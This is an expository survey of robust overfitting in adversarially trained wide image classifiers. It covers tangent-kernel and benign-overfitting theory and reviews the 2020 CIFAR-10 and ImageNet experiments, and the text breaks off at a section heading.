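# Robust overfitting in adversarially trained wide networks, and the tangent-kernel and benign-overfitting explanations

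## Adversarial training, wide networks and the meanings of overfitting

Robust overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, the standard method of making a neural network resist small malicious changes to its inputs. At first, the network becomes harder to fool on both training data and new data. Later in training, it keeps getting harder to fool on the training data but becomes easier to fool on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named the effect in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the share of test images misclassified under attack rose from 43.2% at the best point of training to 51.4% at the end.

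Ordinary training rarely behaves this way. Deep networks can fit their training data perfectly, including wrong labels, and still predict fairly well on new data. Two lines of theory about this had developed before 2020. One approximates a very wide network by a linear model, whose training follows an exact formula. The other concerns when a perfect fit to noisy data does no harm. Theorists have since extended both to models under adversarial attack, where "overfitting" has several easily confused meanings.

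### Adversarial examples and the attack used in training

An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation δ chosen so that a model errs on it. The two usual measures of the perturbation's size are the maximum norm ‖δ‖∞, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖₂, which is its ordinary length. Both belong to the family ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δⱼ|^p)^(1/p), with the maximum norm as the limit when p goes to infinity. The perturbation radius ε is the largest norm the attacker may use. A radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm means each colour value of each pixel can change by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

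Radii in different norms can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation that moves every one of them by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. That is more than three times the Euclidean radius of 128/255 that Rice and colleagues also used.

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation of each training input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem. For a finite training set it reads

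min over θ of the average over i of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L for the loss, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for a training input and its label. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. The outer minimisation is training against that attack: find a bad perturbation for each input, hold it fixed, and take an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed inputs.

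Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of practical size, so training relies on a search. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The projected gradient descent attack (PGD) takes many smaller steps. For a maximum-norm radius it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation inside the allowed radius.
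2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the perturbed point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, which raises the loss.
4. Clip any coordinate of the perturbation that has left the interval from −ε to ε back to the nearer end. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, for instance ten.

How close such a search comes to the true worst case is an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per dataset and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the perturbations lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist. Robust error is the share of inputs misclassified under attack. When PGD supplies the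 attack, robust error is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, because PGD may miss the worst perturbations. Robust accuracy is 100% minus robust error, and standard error is the error rate on unperturbed inputs.

Robust overfitting is the rise of robust test error late in adversarial training while robust training error keeps falling. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on held-out data instead of the last one.

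### The worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear model the inner maximum has an exact answer, and most of the theory starts from it. Take a classifier that predicts the sign of θ·x, with labels y equal to +1 or −1. Its margin on an example is y θ·x, which is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation changes the margin to

y θ·(x + δ) = y θ·x + y θ·δ,

so the attacker only has to make the last term as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality bounds its size by ‖θ‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where the dual exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ of norm ε always attains the bound. The worst-case margin is therefore

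y θ·x − ε‖θ‖_q.

A Euclidean attack (p = 2) introduces the Euclidean norm of the weights, while a maximum-norm attack (p = ∞) introduces the sum of their absolute values, ‖θ‖₁.

Let θ = (3, 4), x = (1, 1), y = +1 and ε = 0.5. The clean margin is 3 + 4 = 7. A Euclidean attack reduces it by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, to 4.5, using the perturbation (−0.3, −0.4), which points in the direction opposite to θ. A maximum-norm attack reduces it by 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, to 3.5, using the perturbation (−0.5, −0.5). The difference is modest in two dimensions, but in d dimensions ‖θ‖₁ can be as much as √d times ‖θ‖₂, a factor of about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

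The loss of margin is the same for every input and depends only on the weights, so a linear classifier is robust when its margins are large relative to the norm of its weights. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) derives a similar result for regression. If a linear predictor has fitted weights θ̂, the true weights are θ, and the attacker can move the input x by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the worst squared error is (|x·(θ̂ − θ)| + ε‖θ̂‖₂)². The first term inside the bracket is the ordinary prediction error. The second remains even when that error is zero and grows with the norm of the fitted weights, so anything in training that increases the norm reduces robustness, whether or not it affects clean accuracy.

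### Fitting noisy labels exactly

A model interpolates when it reproduces every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. With more parameters than training examples, a linear model can usually do this in infinitely many ways. Suppose there is one training example, x = (1, 1) with label 2. The weight vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit it, and (1, 1) is the shortest vector that does. This is the minimum-norm interpolator: of all parameter vectors that fit the training data exactly, the one of smallest Euclidean length. If the training inputs form the rows of a matrix X and the labels a vector y, it equals

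θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

For a linear model, gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to the minimum-norm interpolator. Every gradient is a linear combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, and the only interpolator in that span is the one with the smallest norm.

Classical statistics predicts high test error for such a fit, and this is correct near one model size. As the number of parameters grows towards the number of training examples, test error rises to a peak. It falls again as more parameters are added. This pattern, called double descent, describes how test error changes with model size, whereas robust overfitting develops over training time.

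Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, found the conditions under which the minimum-norm interpolator of noisy data still predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. Interpolation of noisy training data that gives near-optimal error on new data is what they called benign overfitting. Their conditions depend on how the inputs vary. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, and let n be the number of training examples. For each k they define two effective ranks of what remains after the k largest directions:

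r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ².

Both r_k and R_k count roughly how many directions of similar variance are left. If k is the smallest index for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n, label noise of variance σ² adds an error of order σ²(k/n + n/R_k) on new data. The k high-variance directions carry the signal. The fit puts the noise into the many low-variance directions, where clean test inputs vary so little that the noise barely affects predictions.

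Suppose there are 100 training examples, one direction of variance 1, and 10,000 further directions of variance 0.0001 each. Then k is 1 (for any moderate value of the fixed multiple) and R₁ is 10,000. The model fits every wrong label, but the noise adds only about σ²(0.01 + 0.01), or 2% of the noise variance, to its error on clean inputs, up to constants.

The conditions are narrow in one respect. If the distribution of the data stays fixed while n grows, the variances must decay at almost exactly one rate, just fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Benign overfitting comes much more easily when the dimension grows faster than the sample. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, objected that real tasks have a fixed dimension, and they sorted learning methods by where the expected test error goes as n tends to infinity with noisy labels:

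| Kind of overfitting | Limit of test error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the best achievable error | early-stopped deep networks |
| Tempered | worse than the best, better than chance (in regression, finite) | deep networks trained to interpolation; the nearest-neighbour rule |
| Catastrophic | chance level (in regression, infinite) | regression at the double-descent peak; kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel |

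Their evidence on deep networks is experimental. They trained a wide residual network, a common image classifier, to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping a share of the training labels. The test error caused by the flipped labels levelled off above zero as the training set grew. On handwritten digits, the same small network showed tempered overfitting when trained to interpolation and benign behaviour after a single pass through the data. Long training can therefore reduce accuracy even without an attacker, provided the labels are noisy.

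Whether overfitting is benign also depends on the norm being minimised. Optimisers other than gradient descent, such as the widely used Adam, can favour interpolators that are shortest in a different norm. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that benign overfitting extends, under suitable conditions, to the interpolator of smallest ‖θ‖_p for every p above 1, without the earlier assumption of Gaussian data. At p = 1 it can fail. For inputs made of random signs, the excess error grows at least like σ² log n with constant probability. These results concern clean inputs, but a maximum-norm attacker exploits ‖θ‖₁, and the interpolator that minimises ‖θ‖₁ is the one for which fitting noise may not be benign.

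### The tangent kernel and the lazy regime

A deep network is not linear in its parameters, and the formulas above do not apply to it directly. The bridge is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. For a network with a single output f(x), it is the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs:

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

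One gradient step of size η on the squared loss at a training input x′ with label y′ changes the parameters by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′). To first order, this changes the output at any other input x by −η(f(x′) − y′)Θ(x, x′). The kernel Θ(x, x′) therefore measures how much a correction at x′ affects the output at x.

In general the gradients change as the parameters move, so the kernel changes during training, but in a very wide network it changes very little. Take a network with one hidden layer of m units, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. Each unit's gradient is of order 1/√m, so the kernel is an average over m units, and at random initialisation the law of large numbers brings it close to a fixed value. During training each weight moves by order 1/√m, so each term of the average, and hence the kernel, changes by at most that order. The predictions can still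 change much more, because each of the m units contributes a change of order 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and these changes sum to order 1 if they have the same sign.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved a general version for fully connected networks trained on a fixed dataset with squared loss and a small enough learning rate. Throughout training, the change in the kernel and the gap between the network and its linear approximation around the starting parameters are both at most of order 1/√m. In their measurements on 128 handwritten digits, the kernel's change shrank faster with width, closer to 1/m.

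Once the kernel stands still, training has a closed form. Let X now denote the whole set of training inputs, y their labels and f₀ the untrained network. With a small step size, the output after training time t is

f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘ(X,X)t)) (y − f₀(X)).

Along an eigenvector of Θ(X, X) with eigenvalue λ, the share of the training error that remains at time t is e^(−ηλt). When ηt = 5, the error has fallen by over 99% along a direction with λ = 1, but by only 5% along one with λ = 0.01. Jacot and colleagues saw this as a reason for early stopping, which leaves the slow directions largely unfitted, because they expected much of the noise to lie in those directions.

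As t grows without limit the exponential vanishes, provided Θ(X, X) has no zero eigenvalue. Averaged over random initialisations, which cancels f₀, the output becomes

Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y.

At a training input, this closed form returns the training label, so the limit interpolates. It is again the minimum-norm interpolator, with the gradient ∇f(x) in place of the input x. If the training gradients are the rows of a matrix G, then Θ(X, X) = GGᵀ. An infinitely wide network trained to convergence in the ordinary way is therefore a linear regression that fits its noise, which is the

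setting that benign-overfitting theory studies. Whether the fit is benign depends on the kernel, and Mallinar and colleagues place the tangent kernels of standard fully connected networks in the tempered class when the dimension is fixed. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, derived a counterpart of the closed form for adversarial training.

Researchers dispute how much of this holds for networks used in practice. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the term lazy training for when a model follows its linearisation until training stops. They attributed it more to scale than to width, since almost any model trains lazily if its initial output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large enough constant. In the one-hidden-layer network above, the factor 1/√m produces the lazy regime, while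 1/m gives a different infinite-width limit in which the units keep moving. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise explains that very wide networks need not be lazy and can perform better when they are not.

In feature learning, the alternative to lazy training, the network's internal representation changes substantially, and so does the tangent kernel. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks, the usual type for images, lost accuracy when made lazy. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, matched a wide residual network to its linearisation on all of CIFAR-10, though they also found that the gap between the two widens as the dataset grows. Both experiments used ordinary training, so neither settles whether the kernel changes little during adversarial training.

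### Three questions about robustness and overfitting

Results on overfitting and robustness answer at least three different questions, which compare different things.

| Question | What is compared | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Why does robustness fall during adversarial training? | an early and a late checkpoint of one run | adversarial |
| Is the converged adversarially trained model worse than a regularised one? | the end point and a model held back from a full fit | adversarial, to convergence |
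| Does ordinary training that interpolates yield a fragile model? | the same model's error on clean and on attacked inputs | ordinary |

The question about checkpoints concerns robust overfitting in the strict sense. Fu and Wang observed in 2023 that most existing theory analysed converged models and left out how robustness changes during training.

Showing that a converged model is less robust than a regularised one does not show that it lost robustness during training. For example, a run's robust test error could fall from 60% to 50% and level off, while the same model trained with a penalty on its weights reaches 45%. The converged model is worse than the regularised one, but it never lost any robustness. If a run does lose robustness, however, its final model is worse than a regularised one, because stopping at an earlier checkpoint is a form of regularisation.

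The question about ordinary training is less closely related to robust overfitting, because that training involves no attack. Hao and Zhang proved that in linear regression with benign overfitting, and with label noise that is not too small, the clean error of the minimum-norm interpolator goes to zero while its error under a Euclidean attack of fixed radius grows without bound. The illustration with 10,000 small directions shows why. Fitting the noise in 100 labels through directions of such low variance requires a weight vector whose squared length is about 100σ². On clean inputs, these weights add about 0.01σ² to the error. An attacker with a Euclidean radius of only 0.1 can move the input along the weight vector and add about σ², a hundred times as much.

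The fragility of ordinary interpolators can explain robust overfitting only if long adversarial training ends near the model that ordinary training would have produced. Fu and Wang argue that it does in very wide networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

Adversarial training with the one-step FGSM attack can fail more abruptly, with accuracy against PGD dropping to 0% on the training data. This is usually called catastrophic overfitting, a name that comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020). It is unrelated to the catastrophic fitting of noisy labels in the taxonomy of Mallinar and colleagues. A poor starting point for the attack, too large a step, and some learning-rate schedules make the collapse more likely.

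In the runs of catastrophic overfitting that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, accuracy against FGSM jumped at around the thirteenth pass through the data, just as accuracy against PGD collapsed. The network had fitted FGSM, the weak attack used in training, and had become defenceless against PGD, a stronger one. It had not memorised its training set, since accuracy against FGSM jumped on test images as well as training images.

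Robust training error, measured with PGD, distinguishes robust overfitting from the single-step collapse. In robust overfitting it keeps falling while robust test error rises, whereas in the collapse it rises sharply. Attacking a small batch of training images with PGD can therefore reveal the collapse, but detecting robust overfitting requires held-out data. FGSM training can suffer from both, since Rice and colleagues found ordinary robust overfitting there as well.

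## The 2020 image-classification experiments that established robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks to find out how prolonged adversarial training affects robustness on new images. They used four standard image datasets: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which is similar but has a hundred classes; SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers; and the much larger ImageNet.

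### Training runs and results

Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, fairly small residual networks with 18 layers. For the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the team used a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, so its layers have ten times as many channels as the basic design. For ImageNet, they further trained ResNet-50 models that another group had already trained adversarially and released.

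On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a mild weight penalty. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. For SVHN, it started at 0.01. The PGD attack took ten steps of 2/255 for the maximum norm and ten steps of 15/255 for the Euclidean norm. The ImageNet attacks used fewer steps.

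The best robust error is the lowest robust test error of any checkpoint in a run, and the final robust error is the average over the last five epochs. The table gives both as percentages, along with the error on unperturbed test images at the same two points.

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust error | Final robust error | Rise | Clean error, best → final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | maximum, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | 10.2 → 10.0 |
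| SVHN | Euclidean, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 7.2 → 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | maximum, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 13.9 → 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 11.3 → 11.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | maximum, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | 47.3 → 45.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | 37.5 → 39.9 |
| ImageNet | maximum, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 37.0 → 50.5 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, probably 3 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | 40.1 → 63.2 |

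These definitions produce a small gap even without robust overfitting, because the best error is the lowest of many noisy measurements and the final error is an average. On CIFAR-10 the noise is far too small to explain the gap. The robust error rose by 8.2 points, while its standard deviation over the last five epochs was 0.41 points.

The ImageNet figures are the largest in the table, but they are not the strongest evidence. Under the maximum-norm attack, the final error had a standard deviation of 8.87 points. The released model started at 66.4% robust error and reached 62.7% at one favourable checkpoint before it deteriorated. Clean error also rose steeply, so the ImageNet models were getting worse at classification in general. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, clean error fell slightly while robust error rose, so anyone monitoring only clean accuracy would have thought training was still going well.

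On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rise is smaller for the Euclidean attack (radius 128/255) than for the maximum-norm attack (radius 8/255). The Euclidean attack is also the weaker of the two, which suggests that robust overfitting grows with the strength of the attack. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) tested this more directly in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* by training on CIFAR-10 with maximum-norm attacks and varying only the radius, from 2/255 to 8/255 in steps of 2/255. Robust overfitting was slight at 2/255 and became more severe as the radius grew.

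### The learning-rate drop

On CIFAR-10 the robust test error falls sharply just after the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and then climbs for most of the remaining run. The timing makes the abrupt drop look like the cause. To test this, Rice and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with four smoother schedules:

- a reduction of 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs in total
- a straight-line decrease from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150
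- a cosine curve from 0.1 down to 0
- a cyclic schedule that climbs to 0.2 and then returns to 0

Robust overfitting appeared under all four learning-rate schedules. The smoother schedules produced smoother curves, but their best checkpoints were all less robust than the abrupt schedule's. Lowering the learning rate gradually therefore removes the brief gain in robustness but not the later loss.

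Other runs suggest that robust overfitting depends on a low learning rate, whether training starts there or drops to it. On SVHN, where training started at 0.01, robust overfitting began before any drop. Under the Euclidean attack, the robust test error was already rising after the ninth epoch. The ImageNet model for the maximum norm also deteriorated while the learning rate was constant at 0.001. Rice and colleagues inferred that overfitting begins once the learning rate is below a threshold. A natural explanation is that large, noisy updates keep a network from fitting individual training examples closely, although none of these runs isolates that mechanism.

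The size of the learning-rate drop also affected the best checkpoint. When the rate dropped from 0.1 at epoch 100, the best robust error was 49.3% with a new rate of 0.05, 46.7% with the standard 0.01, and 46.0% with 0.006. Robust overfitting followed in every case.

Under the small-step formula for the lazy regime, cutting the learning rate tenfold makes all fitting ten times slower, so the harmful late phase should arrive later. In the experiments it began soon after the cut, which an explanation based on this formula has trouble accounting for. The formula leaves out the noise from taking large steps on small batches, and the experiments suggest that this noise protects robustness early in training.

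### Early stopping and the TRADES comparison

The result changed how researchers should read earlier comparisons of training methods. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, penalizes any change in the predicted class probabilities when an attacker perturbs the input. The original paper reported 43.4% robust error on CIFAR-10, which the field took as a substantial improvement. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to convergence, robust test error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. Their own, slightly stronger PGD attack gave 45.0% at the best checkpoint, and in their full results they compare this figure with the 50.6%, a rise of 5.6 points.

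The public TRADES code trained for only 76 epochs and stopped one epoch after the learning rate dropped, which is close to the best possible moment. The published number therefore included the benefit of early stopping. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack. Early stopping alone could account for the apparent advantage of TRADES over the older PGD method.

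Choosing a checkpoint by its test error uses information that a practitioner should not have, so Rice and colleagues held 1,000 CIFAR-10 images out of training and picked the ResNet-18 checkpoint that did best on them. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so the held-out images gave nearly all of the benefit of choosing by test error.

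A short run can have the same effect as an explicit stopping rule. FGSM training for 50 epochs with a cyclic learning rate ended at 53.2% robust error, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run (53.7%). The 200-epoch run finished at 59.8%. The short run's success depended on its length, since the network underperformed with fewer epochs and overfit again with more.

Early stopping also has theoretical support. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, in the tangent-kernel limit, early stopping gives wide networks the best achievable rate for worst-case regression error, while the error of the minimum-norm interpolator diverges.

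### Penalties, data augmentation and unlabelled images

Rice and colleagues also compared early stopping with other forms of regularisation on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and radius 8/255. They tried penalties on the absolute values (ℓ1) and squares (ℓ2) of the weights. They also tried cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, and mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of images and their labels. The last method added 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels assigned by a standard classifier. The table gives the best setting found for each method.

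| Method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Final clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 | 23.0 |

No method run to the end of training beat early stopping. The weight penalties closed the gap between training and test error only when they were strong enough to raise both. However, early stopping gave higher clean error than training to convergence with weight penalties or cutout.

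The unlabelled images produced by far the best checkpoint, with a robust test error of 40.2%. The 6.9-point gap between best and final error in that row is mostly noise rather than robust overfitting. After training had converged, the robust test error fluctuated within a range of almost ten points from epoch to epoch, without a clear upward trend. A gap between best and final error therefore doesn't prove robust overfitting without the learning curve. Mixup's curves were also noisy, but they drifted down over training, and it does seem to prevent some of the overfitting.

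Readers who look up these numbers will find three inconsistencies, all of which survived from the preprint into the published conference version:

- The difference for the ℓ2 penalty appears as 55.2, a repetition of the final error. The correct subtraction is 55.2 − 46.4 = 8.8. An appendix to the preprint gives a final error of 51.4% instead, which would make the difference 5.0. The lower figure fits better with the claim in the text that ℓ2 was the best explicit penalty, because the ℓ1 penalty reached 53.0%. With either figure, ℓ2 is at least 4.5 points worse than early stopping.
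- The coefficient of the best ℓ2 penalty is 5 × 10⁻³ in a figure caption and 5 × 10⁻² in the text.
- The Euclidean radius for ImageNet is 76/255 in the main table and 128/255 in the text, while the preprint's appendix has 3. The attack took seven steps of length 0.5, which makes sense only for a radius of 3.

None of these affects the main finding.

### Network width and double descent

Double descent suggests a possible explanation for robust overfitting. Larger networks and longer training both let a model fit its data more closely. If robust error depended only on this capacity to fit, its late rise might be the climb towards the double-descent peak, and a sufficiently large network would already be past that peak.

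Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets with width factors up to 20, the largest their hardware could handle. Robust test error at the end of training showed double descent as width increased, rising to a peak near a width factor of 5 and then falling. But the lowest robust test error reached during training kept falling as the networks widened.

| Width factor | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise during training |
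|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

Robust overfitting occurs even in networks well beyond the hump, so it is not the climb towards the peak. The network of width 20 is four times as wide as the one at the hump and still lost 7.0 points during training. Width and training time therefore have separate effects. A wider network is more robust at either checkpoint, and training past the best checkpoint makes a network of any tested width less robust.

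At width 5, the network was still far from fitting all of its adversarial training examples, so the hump, unlike the usual double-descent peak, does not coincide with interpolation. The usual explanation of that peak therefore does not directly apply to the hump.

Early stopping improved robustness more than widening the network did. Doubling the width from 10 to 20 lowered the best error by 1.4 points and the final error by 2.6, while stopping the width-10 network at its best checkpoint lowered its error by 8.2 points. The small ResNet-18 with early stopping (46.9% error) was also more robust than the width-20 network trained to the end.

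The error bars in the width sweep reflect variation over the last five epochs of a run, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a different random seed. The gap shrank a little from width 10 to width 20, but two points are too few to tell whether it would vanish at much greater widths.

### Width and perturbation stability

A few months later, *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) seemed to support the opposite conclusion. The paper split robust accuracy into two parts. A network resists attack on an input only if it classifies the clean input correctly and gives the same answer everywhere within the perturbation radius. The paper used the term *perturbation stability* for the share of inputs that meet the second condition, whether or not the answer is right. A network that always predicts "cat" therefore has perfect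 perturbation stability, even though it is nearly useless as a classifier.

The training loss has a similar structure. For each training example it equals

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − L(θ, x, y) ].

The first term rewards accuracy on clean inputs, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises instability. At λ = 1 the clean losses cancel, leaving standard adversarial training. TRADES measures instability differently.

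Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets of widths 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, for 100 epochs and with three runs per setting. They compared values of λ from 6, the usual choice, to 21, and attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD at radius 8/255. In the table, the share of inputs that are stable but wrong is stability minus robust accuracy. All columns except λ are percentages.

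| Width | Clean accuracy, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust accuracy, λ = 6 | Stable but wrong, λ = 6 | Best λ | Robust accuracy at best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 21.52 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 13.82 | 12 | 55.61 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 13.07 | 18 | 56.43 |

Stability falls with width when λ stays fixed, but most of the widest network's loss is in stability on wrong answers. Its robust accuracy is more than six points higher than the narrowest network's. Robust accuracy drops only between width 5 and width 10, by 0.27 points, which is within the variation between runs. Under the three other attacks that Wu and colleagues tried at the same λ, width 10 had higher robust accuracy than width 5.

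Their practical advice, to retune λ for wider networks, holds up better. Researchers often tuned λ on small networks and reused it on large ones, which left the large networks less robust than they could have been. Raising λ from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's robust accuracy by 2.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.50 points on CIFAR-100. The effect was larger in standard adversarial training, where robust accuracy at width 10 rose from 50.12% at λ = 1 to 55.78% at λ = 2.

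Part of that last gain may come from a reduction in robust overfitting. The 50.12% is much closer to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training than to the 56.8% they measured at their best checkpoint. The comparison is rough because the two teams used networks of different depths and slightly different attacks.

Wu and colleagues also offered a theoretical reason for the lower stability. Within radius ε, an attacker can raise the loss by at most ε times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the input. For a fully connected network of width m and depth H whose weights stay close to their starting values, they proved that this slope is at most of order √(mH). This bound allows steeper slopes in wider networks but doesn't show that they occur, and the proof requires an attack radius that shrinks rapidly with depth. Their measurements during TRADES training on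 CIFAR-10 are better evidence, because the steepest slope the attack encountered was generally larger in wider networks.

### Stability during training

Wu and colleagues observed that perturbation stability declines as training proceeds, and they attributed robust overfitting mainly to this decline rather than to a loss of clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results of Rice and colleagues are consistent with this, since clean error fell by half a point while robust error rose by 8.2 points. The ImageNet results fit less well because clean accuracy also collapsed.

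Stability can fall without overfitting. An untrained network that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable, so almost any learning reduces stability. Early in training, the gain in clean accuracy outweighs this drop. Robust overfitting begins when stability keeps falling but clean accuracy has little room left to improve.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compared the best and last checkpoints of ResNet-18s trained with PGD or TRADES and picked out the test images that only the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack. The last checkpoint still classified the unperturbed versions correctly. The network had kept the information it needed to identify these images, but its decision boundary had moved too close to them.

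Wei and colleagues proposed that during robust overfitting, a network stops using features that different classes share, such as wheels for both cars and trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and measured how much it relied on shared features. This reliance increased until epoch 108, when robust accuracy peaked, and had dropped markedly by the end of training. They argue that a shared feature also raises the score of the wrong class, so the network stops using it as training reduces an already low loss further, even though the feature helps on new images. The evidence is a correlation between feature sharing and robustness, supported by a simplified theoretical model.

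### Attack strength and later scaling studies

Comparing the robustness of networks of different widths requires an attack that is equally effective against all of them. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which vanishes when a network is so confident that its loss rounds to zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) showed that this can badly distort comparisons between widths. In one comparison under a Euclidean attack, a model of width 16 appeared 10.14 points more robust than one of width 1. After the researchers corrected for vanishing losses and a related problem with gradients, the difference was 0.41 points.

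Under Square, an attack that uses no gradients, Wu and colleagues' TRADES networks at λ = 6 reached 49.25% robust accuracy at width 1 and 57.64% at width 10. The benefit of width in their experiments is therefore unlikely to come only from gradients that fail to guide the attack.

Robust overfitting has persisted through changes in the training method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found it in a form of training that limits the average perturbation over the dataset instead of the perturbation of each image. It typically began shortly after the first learning-rate drop, as in the 2020 experiments. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) replaced the usual optimiser with Muon, a newer method for updating the weights. After 10 to 15 epochs, models trained with Muon reached 40–44%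 accuracy against attacks in several norms, compared with 25–35% for standard gradient descent. In several Muon runs, however, the last checkpoint was still much worse than the best.

Recent work on scale provides less evidence about the gap between the best and final checkpoints, because it tends to report one model per size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a very large Wide ResNet and a training set made up mostly of generated images. At a fixed computing budget, however, a network with 79 million parameters beat an earlier record-holder with 267 million. *Concave Certificates* (2026) varied the width of small networks trained adversarially on 1,000 handwritten digits and found that the gap between training and test accuracy did not grow sharply with width. Robust overfitting is measured differently,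 by comparing accuracy on the same test set at two points in training. The 2020 sweep appears to remain the main evidence on how width affects the difference between the best and final checkpoints.

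## A tangent-kernel theorem on long adversarial training

In the 2020 experiments, networks fitted their adversarial training examples increasingly well while losing robustness on new images. Papers from 2019 and 2020 explain the improving fit by proving that adversarial training brings the robust training loss of a sufficiently wide network close to zero. Fu and Wang (ICLR 2024) later explained the loss of robustness by deriving a formula for the whole course of adversarial training in the infinite-width limit. According to the formula, the effect of the attacks fades as training continues, and the network ends up the same as if it had been trained ordinarily.

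### Proofs that wide networks can fit adversarial examples

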